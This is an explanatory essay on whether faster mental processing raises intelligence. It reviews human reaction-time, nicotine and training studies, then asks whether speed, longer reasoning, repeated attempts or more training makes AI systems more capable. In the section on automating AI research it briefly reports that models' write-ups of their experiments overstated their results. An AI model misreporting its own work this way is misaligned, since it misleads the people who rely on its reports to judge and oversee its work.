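Nobody can run a dog's brain, or Einstein's, at a thousand times its normal speed, but people differ in how quickly they respond to simple things. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have been asking whether quicker people are also more intelligent. They usually compare speed with the *general factor* of intelligence, or *g*, a statistical factor that captures the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on other kinds. If being faster raises people's *g*, the causal version of the speed claim is true of at least one kind of mind.

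### How psychologists measure mental speed

Mental speed tests are so easy that anyone could solve them with enough time, as Schmitz, Rotter and Wilhelm explain in *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* (2018). People therefore differ mainly in how long they take.

The most common measure is *reaction time*. In the *Hick task*, a person watches one or more boxes on a screen and presses the matching key as soon as a plus sign appears in one of them. People are slower when there are more boxes. In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023), 200 young adults took 263 milliseconds on average with one box, 321 with two and 402 with four. In some versions, the person starts by holding down a "home" key, so that researchers can separate the time before the hand lifts off, called the decision time, from the time it spends moving.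 *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023) reports that only the decision time is related to intelligence in young adults.

*Inspection time* is how briefly a person can see something and still take it in. To measure it, researchers flash two lines of clearly different lengths, then replace them with another image so the person can't keep studying them. The person says which line looked longer, and the score is the shortest exposure at which they almost never make a mistake. *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence* (2014) reports an average of about 50 milliseconds.

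A third method measures the brain's response directly. Researchers record the voltage at the scalp while a person repeats a task many times, then average the recordings so that unrelated activity cancels out. The average shows several peaks, and the *latency* of a peak is the delay before it appears. *An Investigation of the Slope Parameters of Reaction Times and P3 Latencies* (2021) describes the *P3* as the third positive peak. Researchers link it to attention and *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

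### Why speed looked like the basis of *g*

Early results were contradictory. In 1894 Gilbert tested more than 1,100 children and found that, among children of the same age, those whose teachers rated them as bright reacted fastest. In 1901 Wissler found no relationship between Columbia University students' grades and their results on simple mental tests. Mashburn and colleagues point out that Columbia students were an elite group, and a narrow range of ability tends to hide a correlation. Interest returned in the 1960s, when Roth found that more intelligent people slowed down less as the number of choices increased.

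*Binet's Error* (2017) describes the theory that followed, which was modeled directly on computers. On a very easy task, everybody presumably runs much the same mental program, so anyone who finishes sooner must have a faster processor. A faster processor would also help with every other mental task, which would explain why people who are good at one kind of test tend to be good at the rest.

The psychologist Timothy Salthouse proposed two ways that slow mental processing could lower test scores. A person may run out of time, or may not have the result of one mental step ready when it is needed for the next. For example, someone multiplying 47 by 36 in their head has to finish the second part of the calculation before they forget the result of the first.

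### How strong the link is

*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found that faster people tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) gives the review's correlations between reaction time and general intelligence (*g*) as −0.22 for the simplest task and −0.40 for a task with eight choices. The correlations are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and −1 would mean that a person's reaction time predicts their *g* exactly.

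The table shows what correlations of this size mean, ignoring their sign. The last column gives how often you would be right if you picked two people at random and guessed that the faster one was more intelligent. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The inspection-time and brain-wave figures come from the review by Mashburn and colleagues.

| Measure of speed | Correlation with intelligence | Variation in common | Guess is right |
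|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, one choice | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Reaction time, eight choices | 0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| Inspection time | about 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| Latency of later brain waves (one study) | 0.78 | 61% | 78% |

Someone faster than about 84% of people on the eight-choice task would, on average, have an IQ about 6 points above the mean, but many people are slow with high scores or quick with low ones.

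Part of the link between mental speed and intelligence could come from the time limits on many intelligence tests. Borter and colleagues checked this with a statistical model that separated reasoning ability from the effect of running out of time. The correlation between speed and reasoning weakened from −0.42 to −0.32, so time limits explain only part of the link.

They also separated basic speed, which affects every version of the Hick task equally, from the extra time a person needs as the number of choices grows. Basic speed had almost no relationship with reasoning (−0.07), while the extra time had a moderate one (−0.48). Sheppard and Vernon likewise found that some correlations tend to grow as speed tasks become more complex. This is a problem for the processor theory, because if only the brain's speed mattered, the simplest task should measure it well.

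### Speeding people up with nicotine

A correlation cannot show that speed makes people intelligent. To test that, researchers have to make people faster and see whether their scores rise. *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) tried this with nicotine patches. According to Mashburn and colleagues, participants took a memory test and a matrix reasoning test, which involved finding the missing piece of a pattern. They then put on a nicotine or placebo patch and took another round of tests later that day. A week later they repeated the procedure with the other patch. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which patch contained nicotine.

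There were 47 participants. In a conference abstract, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, in *Faster equals smarter?*, give these results:

| Outcome | *F*(1, 43) | *p* | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time (shorter with nicotine) | 5.29 | .026 | .08 |
| P3 latency (shorter with nicotine) | 7.32 | .010 | .12 |
| Intelligence test score | 3.25 | .078 | .05 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nicotine had no effect, and ω² estimates how much of the variation nicotine accounts for. By the usual standard of *p* < .05, nicotine made people faster but had no detectable effect on their test scores. Schubert and colleagues conclude that this result contradicts theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence.

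That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. The estimated effect on test scores, 5%, is not far below the 8% for reaction time. An *F* value also doesn't show the direction of an effect, so 3.25 could reflect either a rise or a fall in scores. A rise would support the speed theory, and a fall would count against it. If the result is treated as a simple comparison of two averages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about twice the observed difference to slightly past zero, whichever direction the difference was in.

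The effect the theory predicts is also small. If nicotine made people faster by 0.3 standard deviations, and the whole correlation of 0.40 between speed and *g* were causal, scores should rise by 0.3 × 0.40 × 15, or 1.8 IQ points. Assuming people's scores on two sittings of the test correlate at 0.8, an experiment with 47 people would fail to detect a rise of that size about three times in four, though it would very probably detect a change of 5 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a modest increase in speed doesn't greatly raise intelligence, but it can't rule out a small gain.

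In an earlier experiment, reported in *Smoking and raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994), people scored significantly higher on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a difficult test of the same pattern-completion kind, in a session with smoking than in one without. But people know whether they have just smoked, and their expectations could affect how hard they try. Regular smokers who have to go without may also do worse than usual, in which case smoking would only bring them back to normal. *Nicotine and Smoking* (Heishman, Taylor and Henningfield, 1994) reviewed 129 experiments and found that nicotine sped up finger tapping and other movements in nonsmokers and in smokers who had not been deprived of nicotine, but did not reliably improve their thinking.

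Nicotine is an imperfect test of the theory because it changes more than speed. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* found small to moderate improvements in attention and short-term memory that relief from withdrawal could not explain. Even if an experiment clearly showed that nicotine raises intelligence scores, the reason might be better attention rather than faster processing.

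### Good solvers who take longer

Most of this research uses questions that people answer in less than a second. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, looked at problems that can take minutes. They used data on 1,176 young American adults who had taken a matrix test with no time limit and 24 problems arranged from easy to hard. People with a higher *g* were faster on two separate tests of simple speed but slower on the matrix test, where the correlation between *g* and the typical time for a correct answer was 0.5.

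The test's stopping rule alone could have caused this. The test ends when someone gets five problems in a row wrong, so better solvers see more of the hard problems, which take longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people's times on each problem separately. High scorers gave correct answers faster on the first eight problems and more slowly on the other sixteen.

This comparison accounts for the stopping rule but not for lucky guesses. Schirner and colleagues timed only correct answers, which excludes wrong guesses but not lucky ones. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* (2022) warns that guessing usually takes less time than solving a problem and can distort estimates of ability.

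Suppose a hard problem with five possible answers takes 40 seconds to solve and 8 seconds to guess. Of 100 weak solvers, 10 solve it and 90 guess, and 18 of the guesses are right. Their correct answers take 19 seconds on average. Of 100 strong solvers, 60 solve it and 40 guess, and 8 of the guesses are right. Their correct answers take 36 seconds on average. The strong solvers look almost twice as slow, although everyone who solves the problem takes the same time. Guessing should have less effect on easy problems, because nearly everyone can solve them, so it could produce at least part of the crossover that Schirner and colleagues found.

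Other studies disagree about the pattern. *An IRT–Multiple Indicators Multiple Causes (MIMIC) Approach as a Method of Examining* (2018) reports a similar crossover on another test: quick answers were more often right on easy questions, and slow answers were more often right on hard ones. *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing* (2025) describes evidence that more able people do better on matrix problems when they work faster, which one analysis found in nine of ten samples. Both findings could be true, because a good solver may be willing to spend longer on a hard problem than a weak solver is, but still be most likely to succeed when they find the rule quickly.

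An experiment on time pressure gives better evidence that taking time helps. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023) reports that even a mild time limit made people less accurate on Raven's matrices, although on average they finished with half the time left. They also relied less on *constructive matching*, which means working out what the missing piece must look like before checking the options. Their use of another strategy, eliminating wrong options, did not change significantly.

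None of this shows that intelligent people have slow brains. The time a person spends on a problem depends on how fast each mental step is and how many steps they take. High scorers in the study by Schirner and colleagues were quick on the simple tests, so they may have taken more steps on the hard problems or given up later. *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance* (2024) similarly distinguishes careful, sustained effort from general processing speed.

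### Rival explanations

The psychologist Arthur Jensen held that speed is a cause of *g*. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* (2019) describes the idea that complex thinking depends on many elementary operations, such as taking in a symbol or retrieving a word from memory, and that people who do these faster do better at everything built on them. Ageing seems to fit this idea, since older adults react more slowly and reason less well. In one analysis that Mashburn and colleagues cite, adjusting for speed removed about 85% of the age difference in matrix reasoning. But another study removed the age difference by adjusting for attention instead. Since speed and attention both decline with age, it is hard to tell from ageing which of them matters.

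Mashburn and colleagues think that attention is the more basic cause. On their account, a person who can concentrate and ignore distractions will reason better and will also react faster. Several findings favour this view:

- People's slowest reactions predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones do. If a fast brain were the cause, one might expect the fastest reactions to be the most informative. Lapses of attention would explain why some people have more very slow reactions than others, and in one study the pattern disappeared after researchers adjusted for several measures of such lapses.
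- In a small experiment, people did an inspection-time task while repeating aloud a text they heard through headphones, with instructions to put the text first. High scorers on Raven's matrices now did *worse* on inspection time than low scorers, presumably because they were better at keeping their attention on the text. Inspection time cannot then be a pure measure of how fast the brain takes in information.
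- Another experiment varied speed and memory load separately. Giving people more to remember slowed down their processing of pictures. Making the pictures harder to interpret, which also slowed processing, had no substantial effect on how much they remembered.

The last experiment measured working memory, not intelligence, so it supports the attention theory only indirectly. Randall Engle, who co-wrote the review, has spent decades developing that theory. Mashburn and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which attention predicted reasoning but speed did not, and a 2019 study by another team in which speed predicted intelligence but attention did not. The two teams used different tests, and common tests of attention are unreliable for comparing individuals.

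Schubert and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that some structural property of the brain makes people both faster and more intelligent. Brain cells from people with higher IQs fire at higher rates, but they also have longer and more complex branches, through which they receive signals from other cells. The better connections might explain the higher intelligence, with the faster firing as a side effect. Schirner and colleagues offer a more detailed mechanism, which they tested in computer simulations of 650 participants' brains. When brain regions were more closely synchronized, the simulated circuits gathered evidence for longer before deciding and made fewer mistakes. The simulations show that this mechanism could work, but Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that many others might fit the same data.

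Genetic evidence does not settle the matter. Sheppard and Vernon report that much of the correlation between speed and IQ comes from shared genetic influences. Those genes might affect speed, attention or the structure of the brain.

### Research since 2024

Recent work suggests that speed and attention may partly be the same thing. Much of this work uses the *diffusion model*, a mathematical description of how people choose between two answers. The model assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. The *drift rate* is how quickly the evidence builds up towards the right answer, and a separate number represents how much evidence the person wants before answering. The model can therefore distinguish someone who thinks slowly from someone who is merely cautious. Mashburn and colleagues report that drift rates correlate with mental ability at about 0.50.

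*The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* (2024) applies this model to tests of mental control, including attention, and concludes that the only thing the tests have in common is the speed at which people take in information. That would reverse the attention theory. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) also finds that scores on attention and speed tests are highly correlated, and that a common drift-rate factor is related to every other ability in its set of tests.

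But a high drift rate may not mean that the brain runs fast. In *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) argue that it mainly measures how efficiently people gather evidence. Someone on a bad telephone line might understand a message sooner because the caller talks faster or because the line is clearer. Greater efficiency is like the clearer line, which improves the quality of what the listener hears. If Weigard and colleagues are right, much of what psychologists have called mental speed is closer to efficiency.

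Ordinary reaction times reflect even more factors. *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort* (2026) finds that slower older adults tend to have lower drift rates on some tasks, but on those tasks they are also more cautious and take longer on steps other than deciding, such as pressing the key.

### Training people to be faster

If speed causes intelligence, training people to be faster should make them better at other mental tasks. Schirner and colleagues cite evidence that people improve at the speed tasks they practise but not at untrained ones. Practice can help with very similar tasks, though. *Can Training Enhance Face Cognition Abilities in Middle-Aged Adults?* (2014) found that people who practised recognizing faces quickly also got faster at other speed tasks with faces. *Working Memory, Reasoning, and Task Switching Training* (2015)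 found that after a broader training programme, people answered one set of reasoning problems faster but did not get more of them right.

This is weaker evidence against the speed theory than it first appears, because training working memory, the main rival explanation, hasn't raised intelligence either. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) reports an experiment in which people became much better at a demanding memory task and kept most of the improvement for over six months, but their intelligence scores did not rise. People may be learning tricks for the task they practise. If so, neither kind of training has changed the underlying ability, and neither failure is much evidence about what that ability causes.

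### What this implies about machines

People's mental speeds do not differ very much. In the simplest task that Borter and colleagues used, the fastest person averaged 208 milliseconds and the slowest 420, after the researchers had capped a few extreme averages. The slowest person therefore took about twice as long as the fastest, and some of that difference reflects how fast people move their fingers. Computers can differ in speed by a factor of a thousand or more. Because the correlation comes from such a narrow range of speeds, multiplying up the 6 IQ points from the eight-choice task can't reliably predict the intelligence of a machine that is a thousand times faster.

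People who differ in mental speed also differ in attention, memory and brain structure. Moving a program to a faster chip doesn't have to change anything but its speed, and the program may keep making the same mistakes. So even a perfect correlation between speed and *g* in people would not show that a faster chip makes a program more intelligent.

The way speed might help people think may not apply to machines either. A person who thinks slowly can forget an intermediate result before needing it, but a computer can normally keep it in memory as long as necessary. If a whole brain emulation ran a thousand times faster, its memories would presumably fade a thousand times faster too, so it would lose its place in a long calculation just as often as the original person.

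The human evidence doesn't show that enormous speed would be useless, though. The nicotine experiment changed people's speed only slightly, and no experiment could give someone a thousand years to work on a problem. The time-pressure experiment suggests that people reason better when they don't feel rushed, and a faster machine can think more before a deadline.

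## What more computation buys AI systems

A company can change an AI model's speed without changing anything else about it, which isn't possible with a person. It can also let the same model work longer on a question, or use more computation to train a better model. People call all of these "making AI faster" or "giving it more computing power", but they have very different effects on what the AI can do.

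### One model at two speeds

In February 2026 Anthropic started selling its model Claude Opus 4.6 at two speeds. The faster service, *fast mode*, ran 2.5 times as fast and cost six times as much, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's developer guide, *Fast mode*, now lists the service for Claude Opus 5.5 at $40 per million output tokens and says there is "no change to intelligence or capabilities".

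Anthropic sells the product and gives no test scores for the two speeds, but the statement is easy to believe. Each new token depends on the numbers that make up the model and on the text so far, and running the calculation faster changes neither. The price is probably higher because providers usually process many customers' requests together, which keeps the chips busy but slows each answer. Handling fewer requests at once makes each one faster and more expensive.

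Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second and needs 50,000 tokens to work through a tax problem. A fast mode cuts the wait from 500 seconds to 200, but if the model applies a tax rule incorrectly at the ordinary speed, it will probably make the same mistake in fast mode. If a customer needs an answer within 200 seconds, however, fast mode may give a better one, because the ordinary mode can generate only 20,000 tokens in that time.

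In its guide to Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic recommends fast mode when a person is waiting, as in live debugging, and standard speed for long jobs that run unattended. A separate *effort* setting controls how many tokens the model uses on a request. A customer can therefore buy more tokens per second or more tokens per answer, but only the second option gives the model more computation for each answer.

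Differences between models are even harder to reconcile with the claim that speed and intelligence are the same thing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3 out of 10 for speed on the ten-ability test, although GPT-5's total score was more than twice GPT-4's. Hendrycks and colleagues split speed into ten tests worth one point each. Both models got their points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and neither got any for the other seven tests, which include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer quickly.

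This scoring is so coarse that a model could double its reading speed without gaining a point, so the two models may not have been equally fast. But Hendrycks and colleagues also note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in "thinking" mode, so some of its advantage on hard questions may come from taking longer.

### Longer reasoning

A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes, whether the token is an obvious word like "the" or the answer to a hard problem. In a simple design, it does roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion operations per token. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of working first, it does about 10,000 times as much computation before it answers, and each step can build on earlier results.

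Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of longer reasoning alone in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", and it continued. This raised its accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. After several extensions the score stopped rising, and further extensions could send the model into repetitive loops.

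Teaching models to reason has brought much larger gains. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this raised one model's accuracy on the same competition from 15.6% to 71%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer during training, though nobody instructed it to write more, so the gain comes from both learning and longer reasoning.

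*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of writing. Yet GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Giving GPT-4o as much time as o3 would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o had not learned to use the time as well.

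This kind of training also works only if the model already has some ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls that GPT-4 could already reason productively in written steps, which led OpenAI to develop that ability in later models. Vinge's sped-up dog has no comparable ability that training could develop, however much time it has to think.

### Many attempts at the same problem

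A company can also let a model try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, 50 independent attempts give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding.

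Repeated attempts help AI systems much more with some real problems than with others. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that a DeepSeek model repaired 15.9% of a set of faults in real software in one attempt, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of repairing each fault on every attempt, 250 attempts would have repaired practically all of them. It presumably had little or no chance of repairing many of the remaining 44%.

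Someone still has to find the successful attempt among the failures. This is easy when a program can run tests on a repair or check every line of a proof. When no such check is available, a common method is to take the answer the model gives most often. DeepSeek did this with 64 answers per problem and raised its model's score from 71% to 86.7%.

Voting can also make results worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers 20% of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts will almost always choose the most common wrong answer, so the extra computation makes the model more consistent but less accurate.

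Attempts like these can run in parallel, so a company with enough chips can get all 64 answers in the time it takes to get one. A single chip 64 times as fast could produce them one after another in the same time. Extra speed and extra chips are interchangeable here, which is seldom true of one long chain of reasoning.

### When longer reasoning hurts

Some models do worse on certain tasks the longer they reason about a single answer. One task in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) is to count the fruits of a person who has an apple and an orange, but the question includes an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit. Claude models were more likely to be distracted by the extra detail when they reasoned longer. OpenAI's reasoning models were less easily distracted, but were more likely to mistake a question for a famous puzzle it resembled.

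In another task, models predicted students' grades from information about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, and models often started with that assumption. As they reasoned for longer, some gave more weight to sleep or stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors. Showing the models a few worked examples largely corrected the mistake.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show that longer reasoning usually hurts. But they are evidence that it can make a model's answers worse, apparently much as people can talk themselves out of a correct first guess.

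### Search and training as substitutes

On most tests, the reasoning models have still been a large step forward. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a capability index, and the best score on it has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, models began writing out their reasoning, developers did more reinforcement learning, and the models used more inference-time computation. The index can't separate the effects of these changes.

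Progress did not accelerate on one set of tests, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such tight limits. If so, part of the faster progress elsewhere may depend on letting models try things repeatedly.

Board games make it easier to separate training from thinking time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The programs used a trained network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training computation could replace about a 15-fold increase in search during play, until the program was hardly searching at all.

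In Hex, a player can make up for weaker judgement by looking further ahead, and the trade-off between the two is fairly steady. But the rules of Hex are complete and every game has a clear winner, so a program can always generate more positions and find out how they end. A program searching for a better marketing plan has no list of legal moves and can't quickly find out whether a plan works. Developers also have a financial reason to prefer training to search, because they pay for training once but pay for search every time somebody uses the program.

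### What a tenfold increase in training buys

Researchers measure pretraining by its *loss*, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. OpenAI reports loss as *log-perplexity*. GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens (assuming natural logarithms, as is usual). GPT-4's figure of 0.91 corresponds to 2.5 tokens, and the figure of 0.76 reached in 2026 corresponds to 2.1.

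A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts loss from the resources spent on training. The best-known early version comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When model size and the amount of data grow sensibly along with the computation *C*, the loss is proportional to

*C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, so a loss of 2.00 falls to 1.78. Halving the loss would take 2<sup>20</sup> times as much computation, or about a million times. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so there is a minimum loss that no model can go below, which the formula ignores. OpenAI doesn't know what that minimum is for its own data.

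Small changes in loss can come with large changes in ability. Pachocki associates a loss of 0.99 with fluent conversation, 0.91 with productive step-by-step reasoning, and figures below 0.8 with major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which point. Researchers can therefore use scaling laws to predict the next model's loss fairly well, but not what it will be able to do. Genewein and colleagues add that even the simple laws for loss and test scores sometimes fail.

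### How much of the growth comes from faster hardware

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a figure they get by multiplying three yearly growth factors. The table extends each factor over a decade. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

| Source of growth | Per year | Over ten years | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
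| More computation per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times | 17% |
| Higher spending | 2.5 times | 9,500 times | 38% |
| Better algorithms | 3 times | 59,000 times | 45% |
| **Together** | **11.25 times** | **32 billion times** | **100%** |

Faster chips can account for at most the 17%, and probably less, because computation per dollar also rises when chips get cheaper. If computation stopped getting cheaper, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year for as long as the other two trends lasted. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Genewein and colleagues cite one of about sixfold a year, which would reduce hardware's share to 13%.

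These factors aren't independent. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improved algorithms help more in larger training runs. In his invented example, a new design saves only a tenth of the computation in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Without the hardware for large runs, some of the gains credited to algorithms would not appear. Researchers also need computing power to test which ideas work. The 17% therefore understates how much AI progress depends on better hardware.

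Faster chips can lead to a more capable model, as a rough example shows. Suppose a training run needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a company has 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. The run takes 58 days. With chips ten times as fast, the company could train the same model in six days. Or it could train for the full 58 days, do ten times as much computation, and get a model with about 11% lower loss, which might be able to do things the smaller model never could.

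This is good evidence for an indirect form of the causal version. Faster hardware lets a system learn more before its developers need to release it, and the learning produces the new abilities. The company could get the same model by using ten times as many of the slower chips, if the work divided well enough, or by waiting 19 months. The abilities depend on the total amount of computation that goes into learning, and the model keeps them when somebody runs it on slow chips after training.

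Serving speed can help in the same indirect way. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate attempts before it can be trained on them. Running the model faster doesn't improve any single attempt, but it allows more attempts each week, which could make the model's successor better. This works only if the developers have a training method that benefits from more attempts.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

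In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the results, finds that the decline in log-perplexity sped up sharply in February 2026, from about 0.022 a year to 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A scaling law with steady growth in computation would predict that the decline slows, because each tenfold increase in computation lowers log-perplexity by less than the one before.

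Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

The sevenfold speedup in February did not come from an equal increase in chip speed. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power almost at once. If so, the speedup is partly OpenAI catching up, and the rate may not last.

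Another weakness is that the data come from one company and one kind of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurements. He doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test data are limited.

He also observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from reinforcement learning, reasoning and other work after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, also points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. The 2026 figures are therefore strong evidence that pretraining has improved, but they can't measure how much more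 capable the models have become overall.

### Can computation buy research ideas?

AI research is a good place to test whether enough computation can replace insight, because a model can run experiments there without a laboratory. Epoch AI asked models to invent something as good as a training technique from a recent paper they had never seen. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes.

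Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best effort, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also made their results look better than they were. This matters because making many attempts helps only if somebody can tell which ones worked.

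METR has compared people and models on a task where progress is easier to measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps, without using faster chips.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement. It then let six AI models work on an already highly optimized version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. At the human rate, $10,000 would have paid for an improvement of about 4%.

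The models compared better at small budgets. METR uses the term *expenditure horizon* for the amount at which people and an AI get equal results for their money, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. Beyond that point, another dollar spent on the AI's attempts bought less than a dollar spent on human work. The cost of human work is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. In its note on the method, METR (2026) also warns that published accounts of AI contributing to research favour successes, which makes careful tests like this one more useful than a list of impressive examples.

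Both experiments used models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. Microsoft, which had access to OpenAI's test data, put the log-perplexity of GPT-5.6 Sol's underlying model at around 0.82, still well above the 0.76 at which OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began. A later model might do much better with the same budget, but that would be evidence for the value of better training rather than of giving GPT-5.6 Sol more time.

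More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the share of ordinary four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, because agents can speed up research considerably while people still supply many of the ideas.

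### Why mathematics went differently

Extra computation seems to have helped AI systems a great deal in mathematics. The best-known result of 2026 is Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues list others, including the Navier–Stokes proof, a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture (on the limits of quantum speed-ups), and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch. It is unclear whether these results came from running models faster, letting them make more attempts, or using better models.

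OpenAI's experience suggests that its results on open problems came mainly from better models. Pachocki writes that the company had been giving its models such problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results started to appear once it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The earlier models also ran on fast chips and could try problems repeatedly, but they did not produce results like these.

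This comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Mowshowitz objects that lower loss may not have caused the greater mathematical ability, since much else was improving at the same time. For example, the new model may have had more reinforcement learning or a larger reasoning budget. But most of these other explanations are also forms of better training. Only the larger reasoning budget would support the idea that the older models mainly needed more time.

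Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI's batch contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. At a success rate of one in ten thousand, the same batch would probably have produced nothing, while a batch of only 40 problems at the 9% rate would have produced three or four results. Better training raised the success rate, and plentiful computation let the model attempt enough problems to produce hundreds of results.

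Claude took 11 days to write its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At a tenth of the speed, it would have reached the same proof in nearly four months, provided that funding for the chips lasted that long. That would still be quick for such a project.

Mathematics also suits repeated attempts unusually well because a computer can check each proof. In Epoch AI's research test, each idea needed an experiment, and the models judged their results poorly. This difference may explain much of the gap between AI's spectacular proofs and its 15% score on that test, though the proofs also came from newer models.

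The cost of such work is likely to fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware and better algorithms reduce the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year, so a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would need about $250,000 in six years. Many more people could then repeat this year's proofs with this year's models. Cheaper computation would help with problems those models have no real chance of solving mainly by making better models more affordable to train.
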